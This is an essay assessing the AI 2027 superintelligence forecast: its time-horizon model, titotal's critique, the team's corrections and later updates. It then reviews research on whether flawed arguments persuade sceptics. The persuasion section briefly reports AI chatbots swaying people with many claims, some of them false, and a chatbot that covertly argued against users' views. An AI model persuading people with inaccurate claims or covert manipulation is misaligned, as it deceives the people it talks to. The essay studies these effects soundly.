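Suppose the first doubling takes T₀ months, and each later one takes a fraction *a* less time than the one before. The doublings then take T₀, T₀(1 − a), T₀(1 − a)² and so on. Adding up the first n of them gives the time t at which the horizon has doubled n times:

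t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − a·t/T₀) / ln(1 − a). Since n doublings multiply the starting horizon H₀ by 2ⁿ, the horizon at time t is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − a·t/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative because 1 − a is less than 1, so the horizon grows without limit as t approaches T₀/a and the expression in the first brackets shrinks towards zero. The team's central values were a starting horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling of 4.5 months and a reduction of 10%, so the curve reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

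| Months from the start | Horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 160 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

A working year here is 2,000 hours. The months are measured at the 2024 rate of progress, and the model shortened them further to account for AI's help with research. During the first year the two curves are so close that they would be hard to distinguish with noisy data.

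In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main points was that the starting horizon, H₀, does not appear in T₀/a, the time the curve takes to reach infinity. The curve would still reach infinity after 45 months if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

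This matters because readers would expect a forecast based on AI's present abilities to depend on those abilities. With T₀ held fixed, the date the model reaches infinity depends entirely on the reduction, *a*. Lifland told AXRP that the team had chosen 10% because it seemed "roughly reasonable", and the original model included no uncertainty about it. If the count starts in April 2025, a 10% reduction puts infinity around the start of 2029, a 5% reduction in late 2032, and a 2% reduction in early 2044.

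Past data could not show which value was right. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's results, and both fitted well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

In December 2025, the team defended their curve in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it does not help anyone choose *a*.

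They also gave two reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth at all. The first assumes that AI will eventually be better than people at coding tasks of every length. Such an AI would succeed at any task a person could finish, however long, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AI gets there with finite computing power and better algorithms, growth must at some point be faster than exponential.

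The second reason is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a 100-year project probably has most of the skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones may require many separate pieces of knowledge.

Titotal doubted this was true of AI, which learns from examples and has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Titotal also asked what could cause the jumps near the end of the curve, where the horizon goes from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. Developers could gather little new data or computing power in that time, and the model counted AI's help with research separately.

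If one accepts that AI will surpass people at everything, the argument from infinity is good evidence that growth will eventually speed up. But it doesn't establish when, and a forecast of 2027 depends on the timing. Filan asked Lifland whether somebody with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite point in 2045. Lifland replied that the problem was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend that more of them could agree on. He nevertheless raised the weight on faster-than-exponential growth from 45% to about 90% in a later model.

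### The graph that everyone saw

Far more people saw the team's graph of time horizons than read the forecasting model. The team posted the graph on the AI 2027 website, beside an explanation of why they forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027, and shared it on social media. It showed past AI models as dots and a curve that ran through them and rose steeply into 2027.

Titotal found that the curve had not come from the model. Lifland confirmed that the team had drawn it separately to give "a rough sense" of the forecast. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The dot for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest AI on the graph, was at 30 minutes instead of 15. The two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, were missing, and the curve fitted less well with them included. The team said these two models' horizons were too short to be meaningful. But GPT-3's was two seconds,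 and the graph included GPT-3.5, at eight seconds. The team had corrected the dots in later versions before titotal's critique appeared, but the website still showed the original.

The authors had also used the graph to test their forecast. When OpenAI released new models whose time horizons landed on the curve, Alexander wrote that this seemed to support "one of our predictions". Daniel Kokotajlo posted that the data were consistent with the team's prediction, though he warned that it was "way too early to call". Because the curve had been drawn separately from the model, the match was weak evidence that the model was right.

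One commenter on LessWrong called the graph deceptive. Lifland answered that he had meant to plot a real run of the model but ran out of time before the launch. Kokotajlo added that doing so would have been annoying and that the approximation had seemed good enough, given how uncertain everything was. The commenter thanked Lifland for explaining but still worried that the mathematics made the story seem more credible even though it had little to do with how the authors had reached their views.

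The team later found another mistake. They had meant each doubling of the time horizon to get 15% easier, but their code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. The published curve was therefore at the edge of what the forecasting model could produce, and in 2025 it was higher than the model's typical path. New AI systems that landed on the curve were ahead of the model's forecast. The team pointed out in their *Response* that they had understated their case.

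That is good evidence against deliberate deception, because a team trying to make its forecast look conservative would not have published a curve that predicted faster progress than its model did. The error still mattered to readers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. Someone who checked the graph a year later would have thought the forecast had failed badly, even though the model had done well on this measure.

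### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days of the critique. They apologised for the graph, promised to correct several unclear passages and paid titotal $500 under a programme that rewarded people for finding errors. They still maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They initially wrote that the critique would not significantly change their overall median, but Lifland later added a note that it might.

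The most consequential error was in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. Lifland's settings had AI speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.1 in 2025, rising to 8.5 when superhuman coders arrived. When titotal ran the model backwards, it gave a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. Lifland traced this to a mistake in the code. For the halfway point to superhuman coders, the program used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is about 3.1. He had intended it to take the geometric mean of only the gains over unaided work, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives about 1.9. Correcting this mistake alone delayed the median forecast by nine months.

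Titotal made a mistake too. The team had fitted a curve to AI's scores on RE-Bench, but then used their own estimates of when AI would match the best human score. Titotal accused them of leaving those estimates out of the write-up, and called this a falsehood. The estimates were in a table that titotal had overlooked. Titotal retracted the accusation and apologised, but still thought the write-up implied that the fitted curve fed directly into the model. The team agreed that this had not been fully clear and reworded it. They later dropped RE-Bench from the model.

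Another critic, Peter Johnson, also received $500 for finding problems, and the authors made a few improvements of their own. Together, these changes moved the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

A 30% chance of something so momentous within three years is still a serious possibility, so the authors were entitled to keep that conclusion. But the model had originally made 2027 look more likely than not, and a sceptic persuaded by that now had good reason to change their mind back.

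### Why "2027"?

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team started writing in 2024. By publication, 2027 was only the single year he thought most likely, and the authors' medians were later, with Lifland's at 2031. Kokotajlo pointed out that the authors had disclosed this in the first footnote. That footnote is attached to the front-page sentence that calls the scenario "our best guess".

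Alexander was franker on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, where he wrote that the team had kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested thinking of the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Lifland similarly told AXRP that the story depended on its dates, and that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

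This was an understandable reason not to rewrite the story, but it gave readers no reason to expect superintelligence in 2027. The team could easily have stated their medians beside the title. They added a note with their medians to the introduction on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after the launch, "to prevent misunderstandings".

The *AI 2027* team had tried to signal uncertainty in other ways. Kokotajlo introduced the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's forecast by writing that the authors were "highly uncertain, of course". Lifland said they had written two endings partly because they feared a single one would make them look more confident than they were. He also said the title had made people focus on the date more than the team anticipated. He had mixed feelings about this, because some readers fixed on 2027 exactly, but he thought many had moved in the right direction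 by accepting that superintelligence could come quickly.

If so, the title helped some people form a more accurate view. It would have had the same effect on them even if the authors had been wrong about how soon superintelligence might arrive.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

The AI 2027 team defended their model without ever claiming it was free of flaws. They argued that people have to make decisions that depend on timelines anyway. Lifland's example was someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. A student who ignores AI because forecasts of it are speculative is in effect betting that it will not transform legal work soon. The team thought a flawed model combined with intuition was a better guide than intuition alone. They compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though nobody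 expects a real war to follow the script.

They also argued that publishing a model lets other people correct it. This happened when titotal found the problem with the research speed-up by running the code. If Kokotajlo had only stated an intuition about 2027, there would have been no code to check. The essay *The practical value of flawed models* takes their side, though it calls titotal's work phenomenal and its author had also found the faster-than-exponential curve suspicious enough to set its probability to roughly zero.

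Titotal objected that the authors had attached a "shoddy" model to a gripping story and that people were making life decisions because of it, but had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. A commenter on LessWrong added that the forecasters had chosen many of the numbers by intuition. If a forecast is very sensitive to such choices, the commenter wrote, "you might as well draw the graph by hand". Another commenter thought the model was better understood as a check that the authors' views did not contradict known trends. But a reader who sees pages of graphs and simulations will probably assume that the date came from the calculations.

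The defence of flawed models therefore justifies publishing the forecast, as long as readers can tell how much of it is judgement. Lifland admitted that the supplement had not prominently said how much was. He said he had not considered adding a disclaimer before the launch, perhaps because he assumed everyone knew that such forecasts rely on intuition. That would be an honest mistake, but he was also reluctant to add one after titotal's critique, because it might "update non-rationalists too much toward thinking it's useless". By non-rationalists he meant people outside the LessWrong community, who are less used to this kind of forecast.

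This is the closest anyone in the dispute came to knowingly overselling. Lifland knew that some readers might think the forecast was more rigorous than it was, and he hesitated to correct them because he feared they would then trust it too little. But he told the forecast's critics this openly and suggested that his hesitation might be motivated reasoning. Someone trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to volunteer this. By December the team had added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

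The commenter who had written about drawing the graph by hand still had mixed feelings about the critique, because AI 2027 had been "good propaganda if nothing else". Someone replied that people with real reasons for a belief should not need to exaggerate or mislead to spread it. The original commenter then said that they had phrased the remark badly, and had meant that a technical criticism might unfairly discredit a sound report.

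Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the substance of titotal's critique and the decision to show it to the forecasters before publication, but objected to the word "bad" in its title, "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models". Some readers thought he was holding titotal to a stricter standard than the forecasters. One commenter on his post was willing to believe that many people had reviewed AI 2027 before its release, but pointed out that titotal had also consulted its authors at length.

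The commenter was right that "bad" was blunt, but titotal offered it as an opinion and spent thousands of words giving reasons for it. AI 2027 had a year in its title that was earlier than any of its authors' median forecasts, and left the explanation to a footnote. If headlines should be fair, that title needed correcting more than titotal's did, especially as far more people read it.

### "Delayed" doom

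The title caused trouble again in January 2026, after the team released a new model with later dates. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other newspapers ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project complained that several articles implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Some also attributed the new model's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings, as stated on the website.

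Comparing the old modal year with the new medians made the change look bigger than it was. The medians still moved substantially later, Kokotajlo's by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The team accepted some of the blame for the confusion, saying it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. Readers who remembered only the title could easily think the forecasters had been proved wrong, although they had never claimed that 2027 was certain.

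In February the team checked how the scenario's predictions for 2025 had turned out. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the things they could measure was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they put it nearer 75%. They had predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction, though. They were assessing their own forecast, but they didn't choose the more flattering method. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% in February, and they used a method with a lower result because they thought it was better.

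A writer at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The team itself estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. The scenario's whole argument for superintelligence in 2027 depended on that speed-up. A reply on behalf of the team cited AI companies' revenue, which had since exceeded the scenario's figures.

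In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reversed direction in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, making their median forecasts for AGI about a year and a half earlier. Time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed, and AI coding tools had become much more useful and popular. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. His judgement may have been sound, but it again had a large influence on the result.

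In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The team defined this as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

### 2027 after all

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published a *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All the forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work by the end of that year at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

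Their main reason was a new report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR thought perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, though it would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The team calculated that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. AI's help with research, one of the scenario's weakest predictions in February, now seemed to be arriving early.

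The new subtitle was much closer to the authors' beliefs than the old title, because 2027 was now their median year for a superhuman AI researcher. They also warned at the top that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors. Others who took the METR report seriously were less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than a possibility.

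The November forecast is still a forecast, made by some of the same people, so it doesn't show that AI 2027 was right all along or that its critics were quibbling. It also rests on different evidence. In 2025 the team extended a trend in time horizons with a curve whose shape they had largely guessed. In 2026 they had a report on how fast a leading AI company was actually working. Even on Kokotajlo's settings, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the reported one by November.

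If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, the forecasters will deserve credit for their intuition, since most people thought the idea absurd in 2025. They will deserve much less credit for their curve, because one of titotal's alternatives, a plain exponential that continued the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, reached Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder in mid-2027 without approaching infinity.

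Even if the forecast came true in 2027, the missing dots on the graph would still matter and the calculation would still contain a coding error. An official who believed the forecast because of that graph now has better evidence for it, but has to learn about that evidence and stop relying on the graph. Otherwise, the official will give the next sceptic who asks for reasons an argument that its own authors have corrected.

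## Do flawed arguments persuade sceptics, and what does discovery cost?

No published experiment seems to have given sceptics an argument for near-term superintelligence that its author knew to be flawed, and then revealed the flaw. Researchers have separately studied how much arguments about AI change people's views, whether listeners notice false claims, and how trust recovers after a deception. Most of their participants were students or online volunteers, and many of the experiments had nothing to do with AI, so the results may not hold for a sceptical official.

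### How far arguments about AI move people

Scott Alexander ran an early test in 2016 and reported it in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* on his previous blog, Slate Star Codex. More than 3,600 of his readers each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their date of birth. Four essays argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Readers' concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

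The four essays on AI did about equally well, although some commenters thought one of them was terrible. Most of their complaints were about its dry, academic style, so the result doesn't show that bad reasoning persuades as well as good reasoning. One reader did object to the argument itself. She distrusted the essay's list of eminent people who were worried about AI because an outsider couldn't tell whether it was cherry-picked. She gave up when the essay attributed to her a naive belief about AI that she had never held.

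Alexander's readers already liked his writing, and a commenter suggested that some had raised their ratings out of politeness. About a third of the readers did not return for the second survey. Their rating of the likelihood of human-level AI before 2100 also barely changed, from 5.7 out of 10 before reading to 5.9 afterwards.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that superintelligence threatens human extinction, and the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections. Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate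 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their answers most, by 12 percentage points on average, and their confidence in their answers also rose most. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight gave the same answer as before and two gave a lower one. The experts may have noticed weaknesses in the argument, or they may have heard it before. The study had no control group, its audience had chosen to attend, and one of its two researchers was the speaker, so it is only weak evidence about persuasion in general.

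Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each of them one of four short texts to read. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid essay that extends past trends to forecast AGI within a few years, and another was a news article that didn't mention AGI. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

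Some of Field's respondents explained what had put them off. One compared the reasoning to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of extending trends in computer chips until they match the brain. Another complained that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph" and said anyone who could predict the future this way would be rich from the stock market. After a few minutes' reading, these readers rejected the kind of argument that titotal later criticised in AI 2027.

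Long debates may not change people's minds much either. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in spring 2023. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other questions, put it at 0.12%. Both groups studied the other side's case in detail, and they still disagreed enormously at the end. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years, so much of their disagreement with the worried group was about timing.

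None of these researchers set out to use a flawed argument, but their results suggest that one would be most likely to persuade newcomers, whose views have the most room to change and who are least able to find the flaw. Well-informed sceptics are unlikely to be persuaded, and they are the most likely to tell others about the flaw.

### Listeners rarely notice false claims

The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from political persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite competitive debaters. Participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters moved people 8.3 points towards their side, and AI moved them 4.6 points further.

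AI seems to have won simply by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

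This suggests that a claim can persuade people despite being false. It doesn't show that false claims persuade as well as true ones, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly assign persuaders to tell the truth or not. Their participants also had little time or reason to check anything, whereas readers of AI 2027 had months to check its claims and access to the source code.

Listeners seem to want evidence, or something that looks like it. In the election experiments in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots usually persuaded people by being polite and making factual claims, some of them false. Chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports the same pattern for conspiracy theories. An AI that had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument changed fewer minds than any other version. Warning people beforehand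 that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert and open persuasion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, while the other two used an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

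Judging by this experiment, advocates who say openly what they want people to believe probably don't lose much by it. The experiment doesn't prove that candour persuades better, because both chatbots were trying to persuade, and it did not compare sound arguments with flawed ones. The covert chatbot also had to wait for the topic to arise, so many people may have heard little of its case.

Results from chatbots may also overstate how persuasive a human advocate would be, such as a campaigner talking to a senator. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. They discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who knew they were talking to an AI were persuaded more because they argued back less, apparently because they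 thought an AI's mind couldn't be changed.

Follow-up surveys show that persuasion also fades. The third row of the table comes from an earlier experiment on British politics, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025).

| What people read or heard | Immediate effect | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| One essay on AI risk (Slate Star Codex) | 0.5 points out of 10 | About 0.3 points after a month |
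| A text conversation with a human persuader (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 7.3 points out of 100 | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, too small to distinguish from zero |
| A conversation with the AI model GPT-4o (*The Levers of Political Persuasion*) | About 10 points out of 100 | 36% to 42% of the effect after a month |
| A text conversation with one of several newer AI models (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

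A brief change of opinion may be enough for an advocate who needs an official's vote the next day. But if the advocate needs years of public support for a treaty, the rapid fading could remove most of the benefit of a single conversation before anybody discovers the flaw in the argument.

### Do frightening warnings backfire?

Narayanan and Kapoor feared that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from more ordinary dangers of AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

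The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. It did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

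This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines don't displace a person's other worries. Governments and newspapers may behave differently, because a legislature, for example, has limited time in each session. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open the effect on institutions, funding and regulators' attention.

Climate researchers have studied a different fear, that dire messages make people stop listening. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended either bleakly or with possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical of global warming after reading the bleak version. The study is well known but small, and later tests of frightening climate messages have not found a consistent backlash.

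A much larger project, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Messages meant to provoke fear and other negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most, by about 12%. But none of the 11 messages got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and the effects the messages did have came mostly from people who weren't climate sceptics to begin with. An advocate who counts shares could therefore think an alarming message is persuading sceptics when it is mainly reaching people who already agree.

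These experiments tested the effect of how frightening a message was. The bleak climate article could have been accurate, and an advocate can exaggerate calmly, so the results provide little evidence about the harm overstatement does.

### What a refuted argument does to the next one

A sceptic who sees through a weak argument may become harder to persuade with a good one. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who thought that exposure to a weakened attack on a belief would help people resist a stronger one later, as vaccination with a weakened virus protects them from disease.

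McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this in 1961 with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. When students read a strong attack on such a belief, their agreement with it fell to about 6.6 on a 15-point scale, compared with 12.6 for beliefs that had not been attacked. If they had read some arguments against the belief, along with refutations, two days earlier, their agreement fell only to about 10.3. Reading arguments in favour of the belief gave much less protection. In a companion study, the refutations also helped students resist arguments that the refutations had not mentioned.

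The companion study should worry advocates the most. McGuire's results suggest that a sceptic who has read a refutation of the AI 2027 graph might later resist METR's report on Anthropic, even though the refutation's criticisms don't apply to it.

McGuire's experiments differ from the superintelligence debate in two ways. McGuire chose beliefs that people had never had to defend, whereas anyone who doubts superintelligence today has probably argued about it. But later researchers found that inoculation also works on contested subjects, with a moderate effect on average. The second difference is that McGuire's students read each weak argument alongside its refutation, so they had no time to be persuaded by it. An official who believed a flawed argument for six months and then learned the truth might feel foolish or betrayed, which could strengthen the resistance, but might also have found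 better reasons for the belief in the meantime.

An experiment published by Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis in 1953 is closer to the AI debate because it tested arguments about a timeline. In 1949, before the world knew that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, they played American high-school students recordings arguing that the Soviets would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. One recording gave only the arguments for this claim, while the other also discussed the arguments against it. The two were about equally persuasive at first.

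A week later, some of the students heard a recording that argued the opposite. Among those who had originally heard only one side, the persuasive effect almost vanished. The share who still leaned further towards the first recording's conclusion than they had before hearing it was only 2 percentage points larger than the share who had moved away from it. Among those who had originally heard both sides, the difference was 61 points.

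This is a practical reason to avoid selective emphasis whenever opponents will get a chance to reply. But mentioning objections doesn't show that a speaker is honest, because it can be purely a tactic. The two-sided recording also protected belief in a forecast that looked much weaker within months, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

In a 1999 review of 107 studies with about 20,000 participants, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised and refuted objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages (a correlation of about 0.08). Messages that raised objections without refuting them were slightly less persuasive (about −0.05). An advocate who admits that nobody knows how fast time horizons will grow may therefore be less persuasive, but on these figures only very slightly. Most of the studies measured persuasion immediately, before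 any opponent had replied, so they probably understate the benefit of admitting a weakness early.

### Trust after exposure

Confidence makes a speaker more believable at first, but it can make them less believable if they turn out to be wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed this with mock jurors in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). One witness was sure of everything, while another was sure of the main point but unsure of a minor detail. The jurors initially found the fully confident witness more believable, but favoured the other after learning that both had been wrong about the detail.

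A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 30% chance by the end of 2028 resembles the second witness, and one who says "It is coming in 2028" resembles the first. But the jurors learned of the mistake within minutes, whereas a forecaster can benefit from sounding confident for years before the date arrives. By then, the audience may have forgotten the exact words.

In 2019, Tenney and another group of colleagues found that people who expressed too much confidence in words, by making specific claims, lost credibility when the facts came out. People who conveyed the same confidence through their manner lost less, because they could deny having claimed anything definite. This gives advocates an incentive to sound certain without saying anything that can be checked. Forecasters who publish numbers put more of their credibility at risk, but they are more useful to the public.

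Neither experiment separates an honest mistake from a deception. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow tested the effect of lying with a game in which players decided over several rounds whether to trust a partner with money. Trust recovered when partners behaved selfishly at first and then reliably returned a fair share, but it never fully recovered when they had also lied about what they were going to do, even after a promise, an apology and a run of fair behaviour.

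This is the best experimental reason to think knowingly using a flawed argument does more damage than making an honest error. It also fits the negotiation experiments of Rogers and colleagues, in which people who misled with true statements were judged almost as harshly as liars once the facts were known. But the game involved strangers and small sums, and the victims knew for certain that they had been deceived. An advocate can usually claim to have made a mistake, and sceptics may have no way to check.

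The game also leaves it unclear whom the audience would blame, because each player had a single partner. A sceptic who catches one campaigner misleading people might distrust that campaigner, every organisation that warns about AI, or the whole idea of superintelligence. The last two reactions would also harm people who had done nothing wrong.

Research suggests that advocates can admit uncertainty without losing much trust, which weakens one excuse for overselling. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as the unemployment rate, reduced trust only slightly, while saying vaguely that there was some uncertainty reduced it more. The experiments were about present facts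 rather than forecasts, and a range of one percentage point is easier to accept than a range of 20 years. Still, they support giving a legislator a full set of odds rather than a vague caveat.

Telling people that a source is biased reduces its influence. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans in late 2025 and early 2026, the strongest of several warnings about bias in AI models reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness by only 28%. But these people heard about a possible bias before the conversation, whereas someone who learns of a deception afterwards has a personal grievance.

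A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could randomly give sceptics a sound or a flawed argument for short timelines, then tell some of those who read the flawed one about the flaw. Half of that group would hear that the author had made an honest mistake, and the other half that the author had known all along. A few weeks later, everyone would read a sound argument, either from the same author or from someone else. The results would show how much more a knowing error weakens later arguments than an honest one does, and whether it also weakens arguments from other advocates. AI 2027 offered a natural opportunity to study the effect of corrections, since its authors publicly corrected their forecast, but nobody appears to have surveyed the same readers before and after.

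### What changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind

Experiments with short messages may miss what persuades a well-informed sceptic. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews leading AI researchers, had argued for a year and a half that AI models lacked basic abilities to learn on the job. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

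Patel called the speed of progress in mathematics "a really important update". He recalled that in 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation had offered a million dollars each. He also mentioned months of debate, on and off his podcast, and evidence that AI was already speeding up work at AI companies.

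The mathematical results came from companies with an obvious interest in impressing people, and Patel joked that the companies were churning out results to advertise their next models. That didn't make the results less convincing, because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its source. An advocate who offers evidence that others can check this way has much less to fear from exposure.

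Sceptics can still reject the argument that leads from mathematics to superintelligence. Patel argued that AI research, like the parts of mathematics where AI does best, rewards persistence on well-defined problems with measurable results. He acknowledged Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions, but thought AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does. One reader replied that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing of the kind. Patel answered this and other objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and called several compelling.

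Patel is one person, and people are not always good judges of what changed their own minds. He was also unusually able to follow the evidence. Most officials could not say why a theorem matters and would have to rely on somebody like Patel to tell them. His example supports showing sceptics real results, but it doesn't prove that results alone would persuade people who know less.

His forecast, like the AI Futures Project's, could also be wrong. In *AI #194* (2026), Mowshowitz predicted that if 2027 passes quietly, some critics will call everyone who thought superintelligence might arrive that year "discredited". He thought forecasters should then lose some credibility, but only about as much as the statistician Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, after he had given Donald Trump a real chance. That is a reasonable standard for forecasters who published their odds.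 But the newspapers that reported Kokotajlo's "delayed" doom in January paid little attention to the difference between giving odds and making a firm prediction, and an advocate who had promised superintelligence in 2027 would make it harder for anyone to insist on that difference.

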